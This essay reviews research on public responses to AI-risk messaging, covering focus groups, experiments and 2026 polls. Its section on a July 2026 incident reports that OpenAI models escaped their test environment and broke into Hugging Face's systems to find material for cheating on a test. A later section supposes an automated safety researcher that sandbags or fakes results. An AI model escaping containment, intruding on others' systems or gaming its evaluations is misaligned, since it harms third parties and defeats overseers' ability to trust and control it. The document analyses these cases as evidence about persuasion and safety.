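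Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die become defensive and dismiss the message.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect.** People engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

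They also cite the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. News reports of teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots give people an example of one AI harm, but there is no example of AI causing human extinction.

The message test supports the ranking of themes but none of these explanations for it. The paper calls its use of the psychological theories inferential, and some of its results fit them badly. If reminders of death put people off, the theme of weapons of mass destruction should have done very badly, and perhaps the theme of children too, since people in focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers' suicides. If people respond mainly to what affects them personally, it is odd that those aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs. Exponential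 growth bias may well exist, but nobody in the test had to estimate how fast anything would grow. The availability heuristic fits best, because people could easily think of examples for the themes that did well.

The paper also attributes the low score to existential risk being a diffuse, long-term threat. Coxon and Hubinger did not present it that way in 2026, so their warnings might have done better. Menon and Zhang's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people were no more worried when job losses were forecast to come sooner.

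Jobs was the winning theme, but people in the focus groups rarely connected their own job to politics, even though they cared a lot about jobs, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore come first in a test of what would move people to act even if they don't see political action as the answer to the problem it describes.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with current harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also help prevent catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. Under this plan, people worried about extinction would draw more attention to current harms, which is almost the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The researchers concede that the plan might achieve nothing beyond measures such as age limits for chatbots.

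It also tries to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public so much despite being about mass death. It argues that the film had this effect because viewers had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people can point to a real event.

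### Company leaders as messengers

In summer 2026 Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not name the client or give the number of participants. The firm tested a "pro-safety" script and a "techno-optimistic" one that it called the opposition, so the client presumably wanted more regulation of AI.

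In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

This doesn't seem to be because conservatives think AI is safe. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), between 84 and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents called AI at least somewhat risky for society. But that question covered every kind of risk, and someone who worries about scams may still find the idea that AI could cause extinction absurd.

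People might also accept that AI is dangerous but doubt the AI company leaders who say so, since much of the public distrusts them. *There is not one public* cites research suggesting that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy when they think the scientists are acting in the public interest. Company leaders who warn about their own products obviously have other interests too.

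*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how Americans see the people who develop AI. It uses large national surveys run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Respondents rated scientists on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favourable.

| | AI scientists (February 2025) | Scientists in general (February 2025) | Climate scientists (November 2023) |
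|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all 13 qualities | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. AI scientists scored worst on avoiding unintended consequences. Their overall ratings did not improve from 2024 to 2025, although many more people had used AI by then, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the ratings.

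The surveys did not include any warnings from AI scientists, so these ratings don't show that people ignore such warnings. The views behind the ratings could even make a warning more plausible, since someone who thinks AI scientists are clever and careless already believes a mild version of what Hubinger said. Low trust should hurt more when the same scientists go on to say that they are the right people to handle the danger. The surveys also treated AI scientists as a single group, but the public may view Hinton, who left Google to warn people, differently from Altman, who still runs OpenAI.

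Liberals viewed AI scientists slightly more favourably than conservatives did, and the gap was less than a quarter of the gap for climate scientists. The focus groups differed in the same direction, but such a small gap can hardly explain why liberals in those groups found the leaders fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The conservatives may have been reacting to the particular men in the script. With only a few focus groups, the difference could also be due to chance.

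Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, objects to leaders' warnings for a different reason. Airlines stopped advertising their safety because the word "safety" made passengers think of crashes, and she thinks Amodei makes people think of disaster in the same way. This might explain why people dislike AI companies, but it can't explain why the conservatives in the first round were unconvinced, because thinking of disaster would make catastrophe seem more plausible.

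### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the break-in was serious but did limited immediate damage. Observers told him it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

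For its second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei with a simple account of this incident. Respondents no longer thought the future dangers were implausible scaremongering, and many were horrified. Engagious had planned to build credibility by talking about current harms before mentioning catastrophe, but it had not expected to need a real example as well.

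OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility for the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, but most participants in the second round had still not heard about it. This makes it more likely that the script changed their minds, rather than news coverage they had seen before they arrived.

But the script had changed in other ways too. It now acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. Participants responded by naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. The script also called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying it was making people dumber, a claim AI users had rejected because they didn't feel any dumber. There was also other AI news at the time. In the two days before the first round began, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and more than 1,200 employees of leading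 AI companies signed a petition for ways to slow development down (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

The biggest problem is that Engagious removed the company leaders and added the incident at the same time. Conservatives may have just liked the script better without Altman. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to four scripts: one with the leaders, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither.

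The incident probably caused most of the reaction, though. Dropping an unconvincing speaker might stop people from objecting, but it wouldn't horrify them. The incident is also much harder to dismiss as marketing. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible, so listeners don't have to take OpenAI's word that something happened.

The incident supports only part of a warning like Hubinger's. It shows that an AI can escape its developer's control and attack someone else's computers to reach a goal. But it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and an AI that cheats on a test is very different from one that kills everybody. The groups may therefore have changed their views more than the evidence justified. If the availability heuristic explains their reaction, a vivid but unrepresentative story would have persuaded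 them just as well. Still, they had started out thinking that such things happen only in films, and the incident was a good reason to give up that belief.

The Engagious groups tell us only that the danger became more believable. They don't tell us whether anyone now trusted Altman or Amodei more.

The story may also persuade fewer people as it becomes familiar, because those who have already heard about the incident and shrugged won't be horrified to hear about it again. By October, worries about losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation", as Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) put it.

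### Support for rules without belief in catastrophe

The most useful result for policy came from the first round, when the argument for catastrophe was failing with conservatives. Participants supported all six of the measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
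- They would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, a phrase that made them think of bureaucrats. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not apply to China, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

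A campaigner who wants companies to report accidents may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction, let alone by a particular year. People can support a kill switch for many reasons, and someone who backs local control of data centres may be concerned mainly about their electricity bill.

This support is probably shallow, however. Participants had just listened to a list of problems with AI, and agreeing with the proposed solutions required nothing of them. Battiston and colleagues' petitions showed that few people act on the support they state. Support might also fall if people heard a good argument from the other side, which these groups didn't. Participants disbelieved many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem.

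### An hour of argument

The warning at the Harvard book event in March 2026 was much longer. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Harvard's science division and library hosted the event with the Harvard Book Store. Soares and Kestin wrote up the survey, so Soares was helping to measure his own success.

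How far people's estimates of existential risk moved depended strongly on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

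(One other person had heard nothing about it before.) The figure for experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be due to chance. The rest of the pattern is clearer, and it makes sense that an argument most affects people who haven't heard it. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't known much before.

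*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 of about 180 audience members, who answered surveys both before and after the event. Another 40 answered only the first survey. If many of them found Soares unconvincing and left, the matched answers overstate the event's effect.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that 79% of people in his pilot became more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material. At Harvard, only 33% raised their estimates after an hour. These figures don't show that three minutes works better than an hour, because the two studies measured change differently. Wilson asked people whether they had become more concerned, and yes is an easy and polite answer to give someone who has just shown you something alarming. The Harvard survey compared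 each person's answers before and after, which is a stricter test. Its audience was also very worried to begin with, so some of them had little room to raise their estimates.

Neither study had a control group or varied the length of the message, so we don't know how much the extra time matters. The Harvard event does provide some evidence that a warning can hold up under an hour of questions. People's confidence in their estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though they had just heard the counterarguments. Soares also differed from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a messenger because his institute doesn't sell AI. He did have a book to sell, but people are less likely to suspect him of making up the danger to raise money for data centres.

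## Promises that AI will soon solve present problems

Company leaders often promise that AI will soon solve a current problem, such as cancer, climate change or paying for old age. Critics worry that people who believe this will do less about the problem in the meantime. Leaders do suggest doing less in some of the best-known promises, but they call for more work in others.

### Five promises

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued against limiting AI now because it might later help solve the climate problem. On 1 October 2024 he spoke at an energy summit run by a think tank that he funds, according to the newsletter Disconnect. The interviewer asked whether AI's demand for energy was compatible with climate goals. ITPro quotes his reply that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because we aren't organised to do it. He admitted that AI's energy needs would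 be a problem, but said he would rather count on AI to fix the climate problem than restrict AI and have the problem anyway. But if countries are missing their goals because they are badly organised, they may need something other than better technology.

Elon Musk gave similar advice to individuals. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." HousingWire also quotes his condition, "If any of the things that we said are true", which is weak because he made many predictions during the three-hour interview. In the same interview, a host asked whether rules should require satellites to leave orbit on their own (The Singju Post, 2026). Musk, whose company SpaceX runs more satellites than anyone else, replied that he believed "this will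 be a solved problem given the amount of intelligence" on the way.

Sam Altman's promises are grander, but they encourage people less directly to relax. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* listed "fixing the climate" among AI's eventual triumphs, as Fortune (2024) reported. Temple (2024), writing in MIT Technology Review, found this maddening because it suggests that AI's huge use of electricity today doesn't much matter. A reader could easily take it that way, though Altman also warned that the story would not be "entirely positive", a line that PC Gamer highlighted. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else", though good governance is most of the difficulty.

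Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). He said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or weeks, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence*. He also called for guardrails and for coordination between countries. In February 2026 he described DeepMind's mission as "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else", according to Fortune (2026). He was describing his company's plan, not asking others to stop working on present problems, although taken literally the statement puts AI ahead of every other problem.

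Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is the most detailed and careful of the five. Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, including the elimination of most cancer. Those 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" arrives, and the essay describes a world in which everything goes right. He says that technology isn't the only obstacle on climate change, and he thinks getting new medicines to poor countries would take "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy". His dates have also held steady at about 2031 to 2036. In 2024 he considered what the world would be like if all this happened within 7 to 12 years, and in autumn 2026 he predicted cures for most diseases within 5 to 10.

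One passage in the essay comes closer to encouraging delay. Amodei notes that thousands of experts are debating how to fund Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. He says faster medical progress would probably improve the programmes' finances radically. A legislator who dreads raising taxes could take that as a reason to wait. But the improvement also depends on healthier people retiring later, which governments would have to arrange.

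So only Schmidt and Musk really told people to do less now.

### How a promise could make people complacent

Economists use the term moral hazard for the way protection against a loss can make people less careful to avoid it. Wagner, in *How to Think About Climate-Tech Solutions*, gives seat belts and bank bailouts as examples, and recalls that many environmentalists in the 1960s and 1970s disliked nuclear power because its promise of limitless energy undercut their case for saving it. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

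1. A company leader says that AI will solve a problem within a few years.
2. People believe it.
3. They also think the solution will come whatever they do.
4. So they spend less money and effort on the problem now.
5. The solution comes late or solves only part of the problem, and the neglect has made things worse.

The second step is doubtful for much of the public. The focus groups that heard an optimistic script about AI, for example, disbelieved many of its promises. The third step does not hold for anyone who takes Amodei's conditions seriously.

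Doing less can also be sensible. If a vaccine were certain to arrive in two years, a country would be foolish to start building special hospitals that would take ten years to finish. The right choice depends on how likely the solution is and how much worse it would be to be unprepared than to waste effort.

If a woman ignores Musk's advice to stop saving for retirement and turns out not to need the money, she has missed some holidays. If she follows it and does need the money, she will be poor in old age. If being poor is ten times as bad as missing the holidays, she should stop saving only if she thinks the chance that Musk is right is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. She might want savings even then, because Musk predicted in the same interview that AI would bring both a "universal high income" and social unrest. Schrager (2026), who calls herself an AI optimist, replies in *Musk Is Wrong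 About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

A similar calculation applies to climate change. A government that thinks AI has an even chance of making clean energy very cheap by 2035 should still cut emissions now, unless the cuts are very expensive, because much of the carbon dioxide it emits in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries.

### Promises about AI and the environment

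*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested the effect of a promise about AI by randomly assigning 2,142 Americans to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text said that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each text were told that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, but the stated source made almost no difference.

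Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. These are the average changes compared with people who read nothing:

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 (p < 0.0001) | −29.4 (p < 0.0001) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (p = 0.069) | +5.4 (p = 0.027) |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 (p < 0.0001) | −6.3 (p = 0.017) |
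| Preference for an AI thermostat | +11.2 (p = 0.002) | +2.3 (p = 0.557) |
| Expected use of AI chatbots | −0.6 (p = 0.770) | −9.3 (p < 0.0001) |

The p-values are one-sided, so they count only chance results in the direction the researchers had predicted. This makes the test lenient, though the researchers registered their predictions in advance.

According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but in the paper's table the fall missed the usual threshold for statistical significance even on the lenient test. The fall was also small. Average support was about 42 among people who read nothing, so the positive text would have lowered it to about 37, still clearly in favour of stricter rules. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement about jobs had a similarly modest effect on demand for political intervention. Promises may weaken support for regulation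 a little, but neither experiment suggests that they eliminate it.

The text had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. People who read that AI could save energy wanted the government to spend money on making that happen, which doesn't suggest complacency. The text could still have reduced support for other measures, such as a carbon tax or insulation, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask about those. Their text also made a modest promise, with a date 25 years away and a reminder that the outcome would depend mostly on policy. Schmidt's version, in which AI solves the problem and the goals don't matter, might have a different effect.

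The negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, whereas the positive text had no detectable effect on them. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about buildings and the negative one about AI as a whole, so this may not mean that negative claims affect general views of AI more than positive ones do. The positive text did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot, a different use of AI. The study measured so many outcomes that this could be chance, but if the effect is real, a promise about one kind of AI can help to sell another.

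### Faith in technical fixes

Research on climate change comes closer to testing complacency, because it asks whether people who expect technology to save them do less themselves.

*Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (Meijers and Rutjens, 2014) reports four experiments with messages much like the promises of company leaders. The messages portrayed science as advancing so fast that society would soon control environmental and health problems. Students read a short newspaper article that either praised medical advances and climate technology or cast doubt on progress (Rutjens, 2015, *Is science always the environment's best friends?*). Those who read the optimistic article had weaker intentions to do things such as washing clothes at a lower temperature. They also chose fewer organic products on a virtual shopping trip, according to Pacific Standard's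 *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior*.

Meijers and Rutjens explain this with compensatory control theory, which holds that people need to see the world as orderly. If science seems to have things under control, they feel less need to impose order themselves. But the comparison does not rule out that the optimistic article had no effect and the gloomy one made its readers more environmentally friendly. The participants were also students, and buying organic pasta is a small part of dealing with climate change.

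Two large surveys found that people who expect technology to solve climate change are less inclined to act on it. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* analyses answers from 23,395 people in the Netherlands and estimates that believing technology alone can deal with climate change makes people 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their income to fight it. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports that, among 9,199 scientists in 115 countries, those who expected technology to largely solve the problem were 28% less likely to take part in civic climate action.

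Neither survey was an experiment. The Dutch paper's title implies causation, but people who don't want to give up money or flying may adopt a faith in technology because it excuses them, and statistical adjustment can't easily rule that out. The surveys do measure long-held beliefs, which an experiment with one newspaper article can't, and a belief held for ten years could well matter more than reading one article.

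Experiments mostly point against critics' long-standing fear that hearing about solar geoengineering would make people care less about cutting emissions. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports an unusually careful test on 2,284 Americans. The researchers hid the subject of the study among texts on abortion and gene editing. They compared people who read about geoengineering both with people who read about ordinary climate policy and with people who read nothing about climate. Participants could click on climate petitions and give the few pence they earned for correct answers to climate charities. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on donations, clicks, support for a carbon tax or plans to cut emissions. Further tests gave evidence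 against any effect large enough to matter.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite one in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, two in which it increased support for climate action, and one in which it had no effect. They also describe a game in which players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, although those acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found that mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal made little difference to users' support for an environmental charity, except when the messenger or framing was extreme.

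These null results are good evidence that people don't always relax when they hear of a possible technical fix. They are weaker evidence about AI, because geoengineering sounds dangerous. Learning that scientists are considering dimming the sun may make climate change seem worse, but hearing about a possible cure for cancer doesn't make cancer seem worse. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also described geoengineering neutrally and included its risks, whereas Musk told people not to bother saving. His remarks are probably closer to the extreme framings that did have an effect on Facebook.

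A single promise therefore probably has little effect on most people's behaviour, though years of promises might have more. The effect on executives and officials may be more worrying. Schmidt was defending the rapid expansion of data centres, and a few dozen people in those positions can act on his argument without persuading anyone else.

### Coin flips in Goma and Bukavu

The promise of an AI revolution might also affect behaviour by making today's rules seem temporary. *Anticipating AI Revolution* tested this in two cities in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 105 people in Goma and 180 in Bukavu. Some participants learned about AI's revolutionary capabilities before everyone flipped a coin and reported the result. Participants could earn more by lying.

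In this kind of task, researchers can measure how far a group's reported results differ from chance, but they can't tell which individuals lied. If 100 people flip a coin, about 50 should win. If 70 say they won, about 20 of the 50 losers probably lied. In both cities, the people who had heard about the AI revolution reported significantly more wins than the control group.

They also scored higher on a questionnaire about moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for bad behaviour. The researchers had expected this to explain the lying, but it didn't, and they did not identify the cause.

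The samples are too small to settle much. If each person flipped once and the groups were equal in size, the gap in wins had to reach about 19 percentage points in Goma and 15 in Bukavu to be statistically significant. Studies this small detect only large effects and tend to overestimate them. Similar results in two cities make the finding more credible. But lying about a coin for money is very different from neglecting a public problem, and both cities are in a region with decades of armed conflict, where people may have other reasons to think that the rules could change. The experiments justify a larger study elsewhere, preferably one that compares an AI revolution with another kind of upheaval.

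### Leaving safety research to future AI

Complacency could also affect AI safety itself. Some people expect future AI to do most of the research needed to make still more powerful AI safe. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later, but the idea has persisted. Altman puts solving alignment first in his plan for superintelligence, and says elsewhere in the same essay that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month.

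There is a reasonable case for relying on AI to do safety research. The work involves a lot of programming and experiments, which AI already does well. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, while good human researchers are scarce. Some research on today's models may be wasted because it may not apply to very different future ones. And if superintelligence is a few years away, people working alone may not finish in time, which makes help from AI attractive even to those most afraid of it.

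The obvious objection is that people would need to trust an AI before they could rely on its advice about which AIs to trust. An AI with aims of its own could do safety research badly on purpose. One without such aims might still produce research that only looks convincing, because its training rewarded it for convincing people. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were looking for ways to cheat on a test, and an automated safety researcher might try to cheat on its own tests too. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no existing program can check whether an AI will still behave well once it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

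Speed is a problem too, because an AI that can do safety research can also do research on making AI more powerful. Suppose that at today's pace people need six more years to build superintelligence and six more to make it safe. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, both finish in about seven months. But if it makes safety research only five times faster, perhaps because that work is harder to check, safety takes about fourteen months, and superintelligence arrives about seven months before it can be made safe. To avoid that, the company would have to hold back its research on more powerful AI, which is more profitable, until safety research caught up.

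Someone who believes in automated safety research should therefore want more safety work now, at least of certain kinds, rather than wait. Researchers would have to learn how to catch an AI that is faking its results before handing over the research. Governments and companies would have to agree on how to slow down if the results came late.

### The case for making promises

Some of these promises come from people with real achievements. Working out the structure of one protein could take years. CBS News reports that DeepMind's model predicted the structures of 200 million in one year, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Turning a predicted structure into a medicine takes further work, but Hassabis has much better grounds for optimism than Herbert Simon had in 1957.

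Amodei also has a good answer to the objection that clinical trials will slow progress. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well and received approval in nine months. If AI finds much better drugs, trials should get faster.

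Keeping quiet about AI's potential benefits would be misleading and might also be unwise. Amodei argues that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. He says he focuses on AI's dangers because they are what stands between humanity and a very good future. For him, AI's promise is a reason to work on safety, since people who expect a great deal from AI have more to lose if it goes wrong.

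Promises of cures make delaying AI look more harmful. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if AI is going to cure it, each year of delay could mean roughly that many deaths. That is 0.125% of the world's eight billion people, so on a simple count of lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Counting other diseases would raise that threshold several times over, and counting future generations would lower it enormously. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate should be willing to wait a year if waiting removes even a tenth of the danger. But if the whole risk is 1 in 10,000, even eliminating it wouldn't justify a year's delay on this count, and the promised cures would be a good reason to hurry.

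## Opinion polls before and after the warnings of 2026

In the experiments described so far, a few thousand people spent a few minutes reading. In September 2026 a real warning about AI reached a large part of the public almost overnight, and within days several pollsters were asking Americans about AI. Comparing their results with older polls gives some idea of what changed, although several of the obvious comparisons are misleading.

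### The week of 8 September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he also wrote that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

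Evan Hubinger replied the next day. According to Stanciuc, he began with "Jacob is correct here" and then put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. Neither that headline nor the one at CBS News that day included this qualification, so many people probably saw the 10% figure without it.

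### Four ways to ask about extinction

Pollsters have worded their questions about extinction too differently for the results to show a trend. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine things that might wipe out humanity, including AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken for the magazine The Argument three months before Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico the week after his resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September. The questions in this table are paraphrases.

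| Source | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How big is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 37% who said significant or almost certain |
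| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Fear of extinction almost certainly did not fall by 17 points between 2023 and June 2026 and then almost triple in four months, as these figures would imply if read as a trend. The same person could be counted on different sides of the headline figures without changing his views. If Hubinger's own estimate is not far above 10%, for example, he would presumably have told The Argument's pollsters in June that extinction was not likely, but he could have told Public First that there was a significant risk and Quinnipiac that he was very concerned.

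The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how probable an outcome is or how bad it would be. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still say it concerns them. Headlines also tend to overstate the answers. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's 73% as fear, although nearly half of that group were only "somewhat concerned".

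Some of the answers are also hard to take literally. In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. It is unlikely that one American adult in six had considered the matter and become far more pessimistic than the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Some may have meant only that the possibility certainly exists, and others probably chose the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI.

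Questions about policy have the same weakness. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. Pausing won by 48% to 31%. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. People who favoured slowing down had no obvious option in Politico's poll, and many of them probably chose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

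None of the extinction questions in the table mentions a date, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people believe that transformative AI is imminent. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity in 2300 and someone who expects it to happen in 2030 could give every pollster in the table the same answers.

### The same question over several years

Asking the same question repeatedly is a better way to detect a change. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

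The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. If each survey included about 300 liberals, as is roughly normal in a sample of 1,100 Americans, chance could easily produce a difference of 8 points, but not 19. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to be meaningful. Since liberals make up between a quarter and a third of the country, their change alone would raise the national figure by only 5 or 6 points.

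A comparison between 2023 and 2026 covers three years, so it can't show how much of the rise, if any, happened in the week of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. Concern was already growing before then. In a late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% of all adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. In June 2025, fifteen months before Coxon resigned, YouGov put the figure at 43%.

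The division between liberals and conservatives also started earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then barely changed for three years and was 52% again in June 2026. But the two parties moved in opposite directions. Among Democrats the share rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, while among Republicans, who had been the more worried party, it fell by 9 points.

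The reason for this is not obvious. Unfamiliarity with AI is a poor explanation for liberals' greater worry. Liberals do use AI less than conservatives. According to YouGov (2026), 18% of very liberal Americans used it regularly in March, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI often were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

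Party loyalty seems a more promising explanation. President Trump treats AI as an economic priority and has dismissed warnings of existential risk, according to The Express Tribune. Voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support and react against those they dislike. Trump's position could therefore have limited worry among conservatives and increased it among liberals. No poll here tests this, though, and Democrats' general concern about AI was rising well before he returned to office.

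### How far apart the parties are

The September polls showed a wider gap between the parties when they counted only stronger answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", a gap of 24 points between the parties. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 10 points.

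Milder questions produce even more agreement between the parties. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's July survey, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to say that AI was at least somewhat risky. In a May poll described by YouGov (2026), 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. A politician could accurately cite these results to argue that AI worries everyone, or the "very serious" figures to argue that it is becoming a Democratic cause. Republicans are less alarmed than Democrats, but most of them are still worried, and 44% of Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that they wanted a pause.

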